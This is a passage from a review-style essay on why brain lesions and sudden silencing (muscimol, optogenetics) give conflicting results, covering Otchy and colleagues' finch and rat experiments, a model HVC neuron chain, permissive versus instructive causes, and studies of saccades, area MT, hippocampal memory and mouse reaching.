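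The evidence has gaps. Unlike Kansas, no finch received muscimol and then a lesion. The researchers recorded from HVC after one-sided lesions but not under muscimol, so the claim that muscimol in Nif disables HVC in a singing adult is inferred from the babbling song and the earlier recordings from sleeping birds. The recordings after the lesions captured the combined activity of many neurons. The return of the old pattern shows that HVC as a whole was again working much as before, but individual neurons could have changed places in the sequence undetected.

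## The view that sudden silencing disables circuits downstream

Otchy and colleagues attribute the loss of a skill under muscimol to disrupted activity in the neurons that the silenced area normally excites. They argue that brain circuits work only within a fairly narrow range of activity, which depends partly on the balance between excitation and inhibition. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. An input that is always present during a behaviour, even one that carries no information, helps to keep the voltage close enough to the threshold for other signals to make the neuron fire. If that input suddenly stops, neurons that used to fire in response to those signals no longer do, and the circuit can no longer process its other inputs or produce the sequence stored in its connections.

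Neurons that stay too quiet slowly become more excitable. After hours or days they can reach their firing threshold again without the missing input. The connections that store the skill are still in place, so the behaviour returns in its old form. A muscimol injection wears off before this can happen, so the drug looks more damaging than the lesion.

This mechanism would explain several of the results. Finches sing badly in the first hours after a permanent lesion, and HVC's activity recovers over the same few days as the song. Rats return to their own old routines instead of inventing new ones. The mechanism would also explain why rats failed when light excited their motor cortex, since a surge of input can push a downstream circuit out of its working range just as a sudden loss can.

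Researchers had seen similar recoveries elsewhere. In crustaceans, a small network of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. The network recovers after losing an input that modulated it, and researchers usually attribute this to homeostatic regulation. Doctors call the temporary effects of brain damage on distant, undamaged areas diaschisis. Some patients with damage to movement areas improve over days or weeks, and part of this improvement does not depend on rehabilitation. Otchy and colleagues suggest that the same process may contribute to it.

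Otchy and colleagues argue that even if HVC needs no information from Nif to produce the song, such connections probably serve other behaviours. Nif passes auditory signals to HVC that a young finch needs to learn its father's song, and motor cortex is necessary for learning the lever task. On this view, a connection used for learning remains in the adult, and the downstream circuit has adjusted to its constant activity.

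### A chain of 1,200 model neurons

Otchy and colleagues built a computer model to test whether the loss and recovery of excitation could explain their results in finches. It represents HVC as 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each neuron excites all 15 neurons in the next group and no others. A brief pulse makes the first group fire, which makes the second group fire, and so on. One run through all 80 groups stands for one motif. The order of the groups is the model's memory of the song, and Nif has no part in setting it.

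Between bursts of firing, the voltage V of each neuron follows this equation:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I_chain + I_Nif + noise

The left side is the current needed to change the voltage at a given rate, where C is the neuron's capacitance, 1 µF/cm². The terms on the right are the currents that change it:

- −g × (V − V₀) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value V₀ of −60 mV. The leak conductance g is 0.1 mS/cm². Dividing C by g gives 10 milliseconds, the time over which the effect of a brief input fades.
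- I_chain is the input from the previous group. Every spike from every neuron in that group adds 87 nA/cm², which decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
- I_Nif is the input from Nif. It fluctuates over about 50 milliseconds and differs from neuron to neuron, but each neuron receives exactly the same pattern in every run. Its mean is 97 nA/cm² and its standard deviation is 53.
- The noise is a random current that differs in every run, with a strength of 200 nA/cm².

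When the voltage reaches −50 mV, the neuron fires a burst of four spikes, 2 milliseconds apart. Its voltage then resets to −55 mV.

To simulate the lesion, Otchy and colleagues removed I_Nif. Many neurons then failed to reach the threshold. Activity moved along the chain more slowly and often died out before the end.

### Why losing one millivolt can stop the chain

A steady current raises a neuron's voltage by the current divided by the leak conductance. For the average input from Nif, that is 97 nA/cm² divided by 0.1 mS/cm², or about 1 mV, which is only a tenth of the 10 mV gap between rest and threshold. Noise alone changes the voltage by more than Nif's input does, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 mV.

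The loss matters because the remaining input exceeds the threshold by only a little. I used the published values for a rough calculation, ignoring the noise and assuming that the neurons in a group fire together. A full burst from all 15 neurons raises the voltage in the next group by a little over 12 mV, or about 0.8 mV per neuron. The next group reaches threshold when 11 of the 15 fire if Nif provides its average input, but 13 must fire if Nif provides none.

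So a group in which three neurons happen not to fire would have passed the activity on before the lesion, but falls just short after it. If only some neurons in the next group fire, the group after that gets even less input, so a small shortfall can grow along the chain. The length of the chain adds to the risk, because even if each of the 79 handovers succeeded 99% of the time, more than half of all runs would fail before the end.

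The same calculation explains the slower tempo. Without Nif, the voltage has further to climb, so it reaches the threshold after about 7 milliseconds instead of 6.5. Over the whole chain, this adds roughly 40 milliseconds to a run of about half a second, or about 8%. That is the same order of magnitude as the slowing in both the simulations and the birds.

### Three rules for recovery

After each run, model neurons that did not fire become slightly more excitable, and those that fired more than eight spikes, or two bursts, become slightly less excitable. The rest do not change. Otchy and colleagues simulated three versions of this rule, each of which changes a different property of the neuron. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, from the same simplified calculation, of how many silent runs would make up for the average input from Nif.

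| What changes | Step after a silent run | Silent runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firing threshold | Falls by 1 µV | About 1,000 |
| Leak conductance | Falls by 0.1 µS/cm², a thousandth of its starting value | Fewer than 200 |
| Strength of the inputs from the previous group | Rises by 6.7 pA/cm², less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value | About 1,000 |

The figure for the threshold comes from dividing the roughly 970 µV that Nif supplied by the 1 µV that the threshold falls at each step. Lowering the leak works because less current escapes, so the same input raises the voltage further.

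These counts include only runs in which the neuron stays silent, so a neuron that still fires in half of the runs would need twice as many runs in total to make the same adjustment. But it may not need to make up the whole loss, because it stops adjusting once it fires in every run. Otchy and colleagues followed the chain for about 6,000 runs. Under all three rules, neurons became more likely to fire, runs became faster and fewer of them stopped early.

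None of the rules changes which neurons are connected. Lowering the threshold or the leak leaves the connections untouched, and the third rule strengthens all of a neuron's existing inputs equally. The old sequence therefore returns. Each neuron responds only to how much it has been firing and needs no information about how the song should sound, so a circuit could regain a learned skill this way without relearning it.

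### Comparing the model with the birds

The model predicts that after the lesion, motifs will break off early and run slowly, and that both effects will fade. Birds with Nif destroyed on one side completed fewer motifs on the day of the lesion (P = 0.0005) but not significantly fewer afterwards. In birds with lesions on both sides, the drop in completed motifs was not significant (P = 0.07). This is only weak evidence against the model, because those birds did not sing at all on the first day, when the effect should have been largest.

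Both groups sang more slowly, and the birds with lesions on both sides were still slow after a week, when their songs otherwise sounded close to normal. The model can accommodate this because its rules respond to whether a neuron fires, not to when it fires. Once every neuron fires in every run, the rules do nothing more to restore the tempo, even if each group of neurons still fires slightly late.

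The model's agreement with the experiments is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Otchy and colleagues chose its parameters to approximate their results. However, they found the same general behaviour when they repeated the simulations with different values. The model therefore shows that their explanation is workable and does not depend on one particular set of values.

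The model explains the timing of recovery less convincingly. Its neurons adjust only after a run, which stands for a song, so a silent bird would make no progress. But birds with lesions on both sides sang almost normally the first time they sang after the lesions, so much of their recovery took place between songs. One could easily rewrite the model's rules so that neurons respond to their average firing at all times. Such a rule would have something to correct, because HVC's background activity did drop after the lesions.

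The strength of HVC's activity recovered mainly by day, and its pattern mainly overnight. Otchy and colleagues relate this to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis of sleep, which proposes that connections between neurons grow stronger during waking hours and that sleep scales them back while consolidating memories. If that is right, at least two processes restored the song, whereas each simulation contains only one.

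The model also cannot reproduce the long stretches of unstructured sound that finches produced under muscimol, because its activity either reaches the end of the chain or stops. Those sounds were probably driven by the basal ganglia circuit, which the model leaves out. The model describes the milder disruption of song after a lesion better than the collapse under muscimol.

### What the three rules leave open

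All three rules produce a similar recovery, so the explanation does not depend on exactly how neurons regulate themselves. Experimenters have observed all three kinds of adjustment in real neurons. But researchers cannot tell from the fit which of them took place in the finches, or whether any did, because anything that made HVC neurons more excitable would have helped the model recover.

This includes some processes that are closer to compensation. HVC has several other sources of excitation, and if one of them strengthened its connections after Nif was gone, HVC neurons would also fire more readily. That would count as the circuit readjusting if the strengthened input supplied only general excitation, restoring the usual conditions, but as another area replacing Nif if the input specified part of the song. The model includes no input from outside HVC except Nif's, so it cannot distinguish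 between these possibilities. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude other mechanisms.

Researchers could settle part of this by measuring the threshold, leak and connection strengths of individual HVC neurons before and after a lesion. The finch recordings could not show these properties because they combined the activity of many neurons.

The rules in the model assume that a neuron's own firing is the only trigger for adjustment, but *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* describes a case in which it is not. The researchers eliminated the current through an ion channel called Shal in two ways, by removing the channel protein or by giving it a mutation that blocked its pore. Both changes should have had the same effect on the neuron's excitability, and firing returned to normal in both cases, but the neurons compensated through different molecular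 changes. A neuron may therefore respond to how it lost a current as well as to the resulting change in its activity. If that also applies to whole circuits, a long period of silencing might not lead to the same adjustments as a lesion, even if both remove the same input.

The other difficulty is that homeostatic regulation will not necessarily restore a circuit, because neurons can regulate themselves in ways that work against it. *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit* (2026) considers excitatory neurons that are too active, together with the inhibitory neurons that hold them back. More inhibition would help, but if each inhibitory neuron regulates its own firing and has also been driven too hard, it will become less excitable, and the circuit will lose some of the inhibition it needs. Conversely, after the loss of an excitatory input, inhibitory neurons that had fallen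 quiet might become more excitable and suppress their neighbours further. This conflict cannot arise in the HVC model because it contains no inhibitory neurons.

### Permissive and instructive causes

The distinction between permissive and instructive roles comes from developmental biology. In an embryo, one tissue often sends a signal that causes a neighbouring tissue to develop into something new. An instructive signal determines what the neighbouring cells become, while a permissive signal only lets them develop in a way they are already prepared for. The distinction was already established enough for Gurdon (1987) to give it its own section in *Embryonic induction*.

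*Permissive and instructive causality*, a paper on mental health, compares an instructive cause to one billiard ball striking another. The speed and angle of the first ball determine how the second one moves. A permissive cause is more like an open door, which lets people through but does not determine who goes through or when.

Biologists needed the distinction because removing either kind of cause can have a dramatic effect. Hiesinger (2020), in *Brain wiring with composite instructions*, gives the example of a nerve fibre, which cannot grow without proteins that move membrane around inside the cell. These proteins do not determine whether the fibre turns left or right. But a researcher who removed them and found that the fibre never reached its target could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had been guiding it. Otchy and colleagues think that researchers who silence brain areas risk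 the same mistake.

Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive only if it supplies information that is essential to the behaviour and unavailable from anywhere else in the brain. Suppose that motor cortex and the striatum both help to time a rat's lever presses, and that either could do so alone. Motor cortex would not count as instructive, even though the intact rat uses the information it supplies, because the same information would be available from the striatum.

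Quintana and colleagues use the term "instructive" more broadly, so that it can apply to several areas in the same task. They designed a three-stage silencing test to help determine which of these areas the animal relies on by default.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "instructive" means. If a trained animal performs normally at the first test after a lesion, the rest of the brain evidently had all the information it needed, so the lost area was not instructive in the strict sense. It may still have been instructive in the broader sense. Otchy and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the ability of Nif and motor cortex to influence these skills "is not exercised under normal conditions". Recovery after a lesion cannot establish this by itself, because the claim is about the intact animal.

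### A steady input that carries some information

The two roles are also harder to separate when the same input plays both, as Nif's input does in the HVC model. Its average holds the model neurons near their threshold, which is a permissive role in producing the order of the song. The input also fluctuates around that average, moving a neuron's voltage about half a millivolt either way, and the fluctuations are the same in every run. They make particular neurons fire slightly earlier or later, which gives Nif a very small instructive role in the song's rhythm. After Nif is gone, a lower threshold can replace the average but not the fluctuations, so the recovered chain runs through the same sequence without those small shifts in timing.

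Mixed cases like this have led some biologists to doubt that every cause is either instructive or permissive. Hiesinger proposes a continuum in which each factor contributes some share of an overall instruction. Netrin, a protein in the developing spinal cord, was long a textbook example of an instructive signal because it seemed to attract growing nerve fibres from a distance. More than 20 years later, researchers found that removing netrin only from the place it was supposed to attract the fibres to had little effect, while removing it along their route disrupted their growth. Netrin therefore has to be present where the fibres are growing, much like a growth factor, which is a classic permissive signal. Yet an ordinary growth factor can also steer fibres if it is present in one direction and not in another.

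Hiesinger also argues that many small contributions, each of which looks permissive, can together form a specific instruction. Experiments that remove one area at a time can miss such an instruction. If HVC received a little of the song's information from each of several areas, it might cope with the loss of any one of them, and a researcher would label them all permissive. Researchers can test for this by removing the inputs together, as Trusel and colleagues did with four of them. The song still returned, so it is unlikely to depend on information spread across those four.

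Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, try to measure how specific a cause is, using information theory. They find that the measure is not well defined until one states how often the cause takes each of its possible values. For example, suppose that Nif's activity were identical in every song. It would then provide no information about how one song differed from the next, even if the song collapsed without Nif. Now suppose that an experimenter silenced Nif during half of the songs, and that the song was normal with Nif and ruined without it. Knowing whether Nif was active would now provide one bit of information, enough to predict whether the song was normal or ruined. The connection between Nif and HVC is the same in both cases. The only change is that the experimenter has added a state, silence, that does not occur in ordinary singing.

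A deficit under muscimol is therefore poor evidence that an area instructs a behaviour. A better experiment would vary the area's activity within its natural range and look for matching changes in the behaviour. An even better one would silence the area and give its target constant excitation of the same average strength. An immediate return of the behaviour would show that the target needed only the excitation, while a continued deficit would mean that some of the missing pattern probably mattered. Otchy and colleagues did not try this. In the closest experiment in finches, Trusel and colleagues tried to disrupt Nif's signals with pulses of light. The song did not change, which favours a permissive role for Nif.

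### What an area can do and what it normally does

According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky concluded from the experiments that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function, but not necessarily that it normally does. He added that he did not want to say other studies had been wrong. Similarly, if a rat fails when its motor cortex is silenced, motor cortex must be able to influence the movement, directly or indirectly, but it may not have been guiding the movement before the injection.

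Some experiments come closer to showing what kind of influence an area has. Slonina and colleagues describe one in which researchers stimulated parts of monkeys' auditory cortex while the monkeys sorted sounds into categories. Stimulating one part biased the monkeys towards the choice that matched the sound frequency preferred by the neurons at that site, but stimulating a neighbouring part did not. A bias in a predictable direction is more informative than a general failure, because it is hard to produce simply by upsetting the circuits downstream. It suggests that those circuits can use the area's signals as information about a particular sound, though the monkey might rely on other signals without stimulation. In the rats, light in motor cortex only made performance worse, which is weaker evidence of an instructive role.

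The case for a permissive role therefore rests mostly on recovery after lesions, and on an assumption about how quickly one circuit can replace another. According to Scientific American, Ölveczky made the first lesion in a rat that had received muscimol after accidentally damaging its motor cortex during an injection. He decided to destroy the damaged part with a toxin. Ten days later, without practice, the rat could still press the lever correctly. This suggested that the damaged circuit had never been involved because, the article explains, the brain cannot simply switch to a different circuit without practice. That argument is persuasive if the other circuit would have had to learn the skill from the beginning, but much less so if it had learned the skill alongside motor cortex during training and could already produce it alone.

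Wolff and Ölveczky still value sudden manipulations as a way to inform models of how circuits work and to explain what the different parts do. Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds at Duke University, told Scientific American that the risk of misreading the results is greatest in circuits that nobody has yet mapped. Otchy and colleagues already knew from earlier lesions that finches could sing without Nif, and from the anatomy that they should look for a disturbance in HVC, but a researcher who silences an unfamiliar area and sees a behaviour fail has neither kind of evidence.

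## The view that spare circuits take over after a lesion

Other researchers think the lesion is the more misleading experiment. If another circuit has taken over by the time of the test, normal performance shows only that the brain can manage without the area once it has had time to adjust. On this view, the deficit after sudden silencing shows what the intact brain relies on.

Bell and Bultitude come close to this view, although they also present the finch experiments as a warning about off-target effects. They write that temporary methods offer the best chance to see the immediate consequences of losing an area, before the network reorganises or the animal adopts a new strategy. Slonina and colleagues think other circuits can probably take over even from an area that originally had an instructive role. The animal might relearn the task, solve it with different cues or recruit different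 circuits.

### Two routes for moving the eyes

Bell and Bultitude illustrate the argument with saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one target to another. Two areas of the monkey's brain can start a saccade: the frontal eye field, in the frontal cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Each connects directly to the brainstem circuits that drive the eye muscles, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes jump almost immediately.

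Schiller, True and Conway (1979) reported in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* that monkeys had only subtle deficits after losing one of these pathways but lost control of their saccades after losing both. MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes a test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while researchers tracked where they looked. Removing both frontal eye fields, or both colliculi, caused relatively small deficits. After the researchers removed all four structures, the monkeys made practically no eye movements towards the apple but still picked out the pieces by hand and ate them. They still wanted the food, so the problem lay fairly specifically in aiming the eyes.

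Temporarily inactivating just one area has clearer effects. Sommer and Tehovnik (1997), in *Reversible inactivation of macaque frontal eye field*, infused the local anaesthetic lidocaine into part of one frontal eye field. The monkey then had trouble looking towards places on the opposite side where a target had just disappeared, and could not hold its gaze steady on lights on that side. In darkness, its eyes drifted towards the side of the injection. Dias and colleagues (1995) injected drugs into the same area and judged the effects much more substantial than the long-term effects of removing it.

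If each route could produce normal saccades alone from the start, suddenly silencing one should have little effect. Something must therefore change after a permanent lesion. Bell and Bultitude describe a direct test in which researchers silenced the colliculus with lidocaine and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, which should still have been able to reach the brainstem through its own connection. No saccade followed in about half of the cases, and in the rest the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. Bell and Bultitude infer that one structure can compensate for the permanent loss of the other, but only after the circuit has had time to reorganise.

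The downstream explanation fits this experiment too. The brainstem circuits normally receive input from the colliculus, and suddenly losing it may leave them unable to respond properly to the frontal eye field. Silencing the frontal eye field also disturbs the colliculus. When Tyler Peel cooled the frontal eye field for a doctoral thesis, activity in the colliculus on the same side fell and the monkeys' saccades started later. A delay in the colliculus's own saccade signals best explained the slower reactions. The colliculus is therefore not working normally when researchers test whether it can take over.

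The double removal shows that the recovered saccades depend on the surviving structure, but it does not show whether that structure acquired a new function or only regained one it had before.

The recovery is also less complete than the early tests suggested. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, showed monkeys two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. On these harder tests, lesions of the frontal eye field caused large, lasting deficits.

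### Motion vision after damage to area MT

The timing of a test can change the result even when the method of removal stays the same. Newsome and Paré (1988) damaged area MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) summarise the experiment in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*. The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together, up or down, and the rest moved at random. They reported the direction by looking at one of two lights and got a drink if they were right. The researchers defined the threshold as the percentage of dots that had to move together for a monkey to be right 82% of the time.

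They then injected ibotenic acid into MT on one side, at the point representing the part of the visual field where the dots appeared. A single injection usually destroyed only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, the monkey's thresholds were three to eight times as high as before. Thresholds in the other half of its visual field had not changed. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes in the affected half as well as before, so the lesion had not simply made it inattentive or partly blind. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

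With daily practice, the first monkey's thresholds returned to normal within a week. A researcher who waited that long before testing the monkey would have found no sign that MT contributes to seeing motion.

Some of this recovery may have depended on the undamaged part of MT. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side. The monkey's thresholds improved after the first week but stayed permanently higher than before the lesion. Newsome and colleagues conclude that pathways outside MT were responsible for some of the recovery.

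They also considered that MT might supply only "a tonic, nonspecific drive" to another area that judges the direction, the kind of explanation that Otchy and colleagues would propose 25 years later. Two further experiments make this unlikely. Recordings showed that MT neurons carry precise enough information for the task. One neuron's responses could distinguish the two directions when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% in the same session. Small electric currents passed into groups of these neurons also changed the monkeys' judgements.

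MT therefore seems to be instructive in the broader sense, since it supplies information that the monkey uses. Yet monkeys recover wholly or partly from damage to it, which is good evidence against treating recovery as a sign that an area is permissive. But the monkeys practised every day, which gave them an opportunity the rats and finches did not have to learn to use other signals.

### Rats that lose their hearing for a few hours

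Rats without auditory cortex on either side can detect tones and tell frequencies apart almost as well as intact rats. Talwar, Musial and Gerstein (2001), in *Role of Mammalian Auditory Cortex in the Perception of Elementary Sound Properties*, pointed out that these lesion results show the cortex is not essential in the long run, but leave open whether it normally takes part. To find out, they applied muscimol to primary auditory cortex on both sides while rats performed a simple listening task, and recorded electrical responses to sound from the surface of the cortex.

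Soon after receiving muscimol, the rats were profoundly unable to detect tones. They began to recover after a few hours, first detecting tones and much later distinguishing frequencies. Parts of the electrical response had vanished almost instantly, leaving an underlying wave whose size was related to how badly the rats performed. Talwar and colleagues concluded that auditory cortex is directly involved in basic hearing, and that recovery had hidden this in the lesion experiments.

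Their results do not exclude a permissive role. They suggest that normal hearing requires "a critical amount of activity" in auditory cortex, which would also be true if the cortex only kept other auditory areas working. Deciding between these possibilities would require recordings from the areas that receive the cortex's signals, but the experiment monitored only the cortex.

The size of the deficit also depends on how researchers deliver the drug. Slonina and colleagues surveyed such experiments and list severe deficits after 20 micrograms of muscimol on the surface of the cortex, but only a mild deficit in telling frequencies apart after injections at four sites. They note that a drug's spread is harder to control when it is applied to the surface. Differences in how much tissue the drug reached may therefore explain some of the disagreement between lesions and silencing in auditory cortex.

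### A memory that survives longer silencing

Muscimol and lesions differ in several ways besides how long they silence an area. In *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*, Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011) varied only the duration, using the same tool on the same area.

They studied the hippocampus, which animals need to remember a place where they recently received an electric shock. Earlier experiments had found that lesioning the hippocampus a day after training abolishes this memory, but lesioning it several weeks later does not. The usual interpretation is that the cortex gradually takes over storage of the memory.

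Goshen and colleagues gave mice shocks in a chamber, returned them to it later and measured how much of the time they froze in fear. They used a virus to make excitatory neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus, produce a protein that suppresses their firing under green light. Four weeks after training, mice with CA1 silenced during the test froze 14% of the time, compared with 70% for control mice. The next day, without the light, they froze about as much as the controls. Light still blocked the memory 12 weeks after training. Switching the light on midway through a test, after the mice had recognised the chamber, also stopped them from freezing.

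Unlike light, drugs that silenced the hippocampus a month after training left the memory intact, as a lesion does. The researchers suspected that the drugs acted slowly enough for the brain to adjust before the test. To check this, they switched the light on 30 minutes before the test in some mice and left it on throughout.

| Age of the memory | When CA1 was silent | Time spent freezing, CA1 silenced | Time spent freezing, controls |
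|---|---|---|---|
| A few days at most | During the test only | 6% (5 mice) | 43% (4 mice) |
| A few days at most | From 30 minutes before the test | 4% (3 mice) | 32% (7 mice) |
| Four weeks | During the test only | 27% (8 mice) | 73% (4 mice) |
| Four weeks | From 30 minutes before the test | 68% (4 mice) | 70% (3 mice) |

Longer silencing spared the old memory. When the researchers retested the same mice the next day with light only during the test, freezing fell to 28%, compared with 56% in the controls. The longer light still blocked a recent memory, and it suppressed firing for the full 30 minutes in slices of brain tissue, so the old memory did not survive simply because the light had stopped affecting the neurons. The groups were very small, but retesting the same mice makes it less likely that the result came from chance differences between the groups.

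The researchers then looked for a circuit that might have taken over. They stained the brains for c-Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active. Compared with control mice, the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, was less active when CA1 was silenced only during the test, but more active after the longer silencing. Silencing the cingulate impaired month-old memories but not day-old ones. Goshen and colleagues propose that the hippocampus normally activates an old memory, and that the cingulate compensates if the hippocampus stays silent long enough.

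Otchy's explanation could account for the same pattern. The cingulate might be able to support recall without CA1, but fail when CA1's input suddenly stops and then recover within half an hour. Its unusually high activity could reflect compensation or a circuit overshooting as it readjusts. To test whether any sudden loss of input would disrupt recall, Goshen and colleagues silenced the olfactory bulbs, another major source of input to the cortex. The mice remembered normally. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not rule out a contribution from the sudden loss of CA1, whose influence on the cingulate may be much greater.

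In another experiment, described in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017), researchers silenced the 6% of CA1 neurons that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. Other CA1 neurons, previously quiet, quickly became active and formed a different map of the place. The mice then lost their preference for it, so the new map did not preserve the learned behaviour. Denny and colleagues suggest that brief and prolonged interventions may engage different compensating circuits, and cite Goshen's and Otchy's experiments as examples.

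### Reactions to the 2015 paper

Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics and the senior author of the hippocampus study, was not surprised by Otchy and colleagues' results, according to Scientific American. He said the brain is a dynamic system that works on several time scales, so any manipulation may show only part of the picture. This fits compensation by spare circuits and a temporary disturbance downstream equally well.

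Thomas Südhof, a neuroscientist at Stanford, wrote a commentary on the paper for *Nature*. In *Experimental mismatch in neural circuits* (2015), he says the mismatch raises new questions about how best to analyse neural circuits. Yirka (2015) reports in *Researchers find discrepancies in brain reactions* that Südhof also suggests ways for researchers to proceed.

Yirka also writes in the news article that lesions briefly impaired both the rats and the finches, although Otchy and colleagues did not test any rat that early. Such a deficit would fit both explanations anyway, because an animal should fail at first and then improve whether a disturbed circuit is regaining its balance or a spare circuit is taking over.

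### Removing the supposed substitute

If a spare circuit has taken over a behaviour, destroying that circuit should abolish the recovery. This result alone doesn't show a takeover, because the behaviour may have depended on the second circuit all along. A trained rat that had recovered from the loss of motor cortex would presumably fail if it then lost its dorsolateral striatum, but rats with an intact motor cortex also fail after losing that area. The researcher also has to show that an animal can perform the behaviour without the second circuit when the original area is intact.

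The frontal eye field and superior colliculus meet both conditions, but the cingulate cortex does not, because silencing it alone already impairs old fear memories. Goshen and colleagues did not silence the cingulate in mice that had adjusted to the loss of CA1, and a failure of recall in that experiment would have been hard to interpret.

Even a result that meets both conditions can mislead. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which monkeys had only mild trouble recognising objects after losing either the amygdala or the hippocampus, but severe trouble after losing both. This suggested that each structure could compensate for the loss of the other, but removing them by suction had also damaged the neighbouring rhinal cortex. Later experiments found a similar memory deficit after lesions of the rhinal cortex alone, and no deficit after toxin lesions that destroyed both the amygdala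 and the hippocampus but spared the rhinal cortex. The same mistake is less likely with the frontal eye field and the colliculus, which lie far apart.

Researchers have made a similar test of motion vision. Monkeys with MT lesions at first have trouble following a moving target smoothly with their eyes. *Recovery of function after lesions in the superior temporal sulcus* (Yamasaki and Wurtz, 1991) reports that the monkeys usually recover within days to weeks, taking longer if they have lost more of MT. After a lesion that removed all of MT and nearly all of the neighbouring area MST, recovery was still incomplete more than seven months later. MST may therefore help to replace MT. But if MST also contributes to these eye movements in intact monkeys, the larger lesion may just have removed more of the original circuit.

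Monkeys that lose primary visual cortex on one side can also regain accurate saccades. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% in about eight weeks. *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* suggests that parietal cortex is part of the route that survives the lesion.

The equivalent tests ruled out the most obvious substitutes, which were the motor cortex on the other side of the brain in rats and three other song areas in finches.

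### Skills that return unchanged

Takeover by another circuit is most plausible when an animal can pass the test in more than one way, because the substitute then doesn't have to reproduce exactly what the lost area did. A mouse can freeze for the same length of time whether it remembers the chamber in detail or only vaguely. According to some theories of memory, the detailed memory needs the hippocampus, while the cortex holds a less detailed version. Similarly, a monkey that has lost some of its motion-sensitive neurons can practise using the signals that remain.

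The rats and finches are harder to explain this way, because each animal returned to its own movements or song without practice, and a circuit new to the task would have had to reproduce them. In the finches, the old pattern of activity in HVC also returned, so any substitute for Nif must have allowed HVC to produce the same sequence as before.

If the spare circuit had learned the skill alongside the lost area and already held a complete copy, as a supporter of the takeover view could argue, the rats should have been able to use that copy under muscimol. They failed, perhaps because switching to the copy takes time. Goshen's mice adjusted within half an hour, but the rats were still failing an hour and a half after their injections, so the switch would have to be much slower in rats.

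If takeover is slower because the sudden loss of input first disables the circuit that holds the copy, the takeover view becomes very similar to Otchy's. On both views, a circuit that already contains the skill would stop working for a while and later recover. The views would still differ on whether motor cortex helped produce the movement before researchers silenced or removed it.

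## The view that the area's role depends on task and training

Both explanations so far assume that motor cortex has one role in a learned skill, but they differ over which experiment reveals it. If its role instead varies with the task and with training, opposite results from two experiments may both be correct because the experiments concern different behaviours.

The problem dates back at least to a medical congress in London in August 1881, where Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles after losing large parts of its cortex. David Ferrier presented a monkey with severe paralysis on one side after a lesion confined to motor cortex, and warned against generalising from dogs to monkeys. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) recount this debate in *A robust role for motor cortex* and argue that it never really ended. In rats, they write, the most consistent lasting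 effect of motor cortex lesions is trouble turning the wrist and moving the digits separately when grasping food.

### Mice that stop in mid-reach

Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, trained mice to reach for a food pellet when they heard a tone. The mice's heads were fixed in place. Each mouse had to lift its paw, open it, grab the pellet, turn the paw, bring it to its mouth and chew. Performance stabilised after about 15 sessions, with a median success rate of 74%. The researchers then silenced parts of the cortex with light, in fewer than 20% of trials so that the mice had little chance to adapt.

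When light silenced the sensorimotor cortex opposite the paw from the start of the tone, the mice began to reach in only 35 of 459 trials, compared with 3,675 of 3,692 without light. Silencing visual cortex, frontal cortex or the sensorimotor cortex on the other side had practically no effect. If the light came on during a reach, the paw froze in mid-air. In one representative mouse this took 72 to 170 milliseconds, long enough for the paw to move on to the next step of the reach before it stopped. When the light went off, the mice reached again.

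The same silencing did not affect several untrained movements. Mice still groomed, chewed and licked up a pellet placed close to the mouth, sometimes moving a forelimb towards it. They evidently still wanted the food and could move the limb and respond to the tone.

Guo and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Kawai and colleagues' lesion experiments because the rats in those experiments only had to learn a time interval, whereas their mice had to learn where the pellet was and reach it precisely. They add that the one rat whose performance fell significantly after its lesions was also unusual in making precise movements to the lever. They also suggest that silencing the area with light acts too quickly for the brain to compensate. The reviewers, whose letter *eLife* published alongside *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, saw no contradiction to explain,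 because Kawai and colleagues would have classed this reach as dexterous.

The difference between tasks explains only part of the mismatch. Permanent lesions also impair this kind of reaching, so both methods indicate that motor cortex matters for it. But sudden silencing again looks more damaging than a lesion to the reaching part of the movement. After a lesion, an animal may regain the ability to extend its paw towards the food while still grasping badly, whereas the silenced mice usually did not even lift the paw.

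The mice also reached when there was no tone and no pellet, grabbing at the empty tray about a quarter of a second after the light went off in 192 of 224 trials. Untrained mice did not do this, and well-fed mice did it much less often. The reaching was most reliable after at least two seconds of silencing, which also made cortical neurons fire strongly when the light ended.

This burst of firing seems too crude to specify a whole reach, yet the paw reached the target accurately from several starting positions. The burst more likely triggered a movement the brain had already stored. Guo and colleagues accept that the movement may be stored outside the cortex, and the reviewers suggested that the cortex might supply only non-specific excitation. The experiment shows that the reach needs motor cortex, but not whether motor cortex instructs the movement or only permits it.

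### A need that fades with practice

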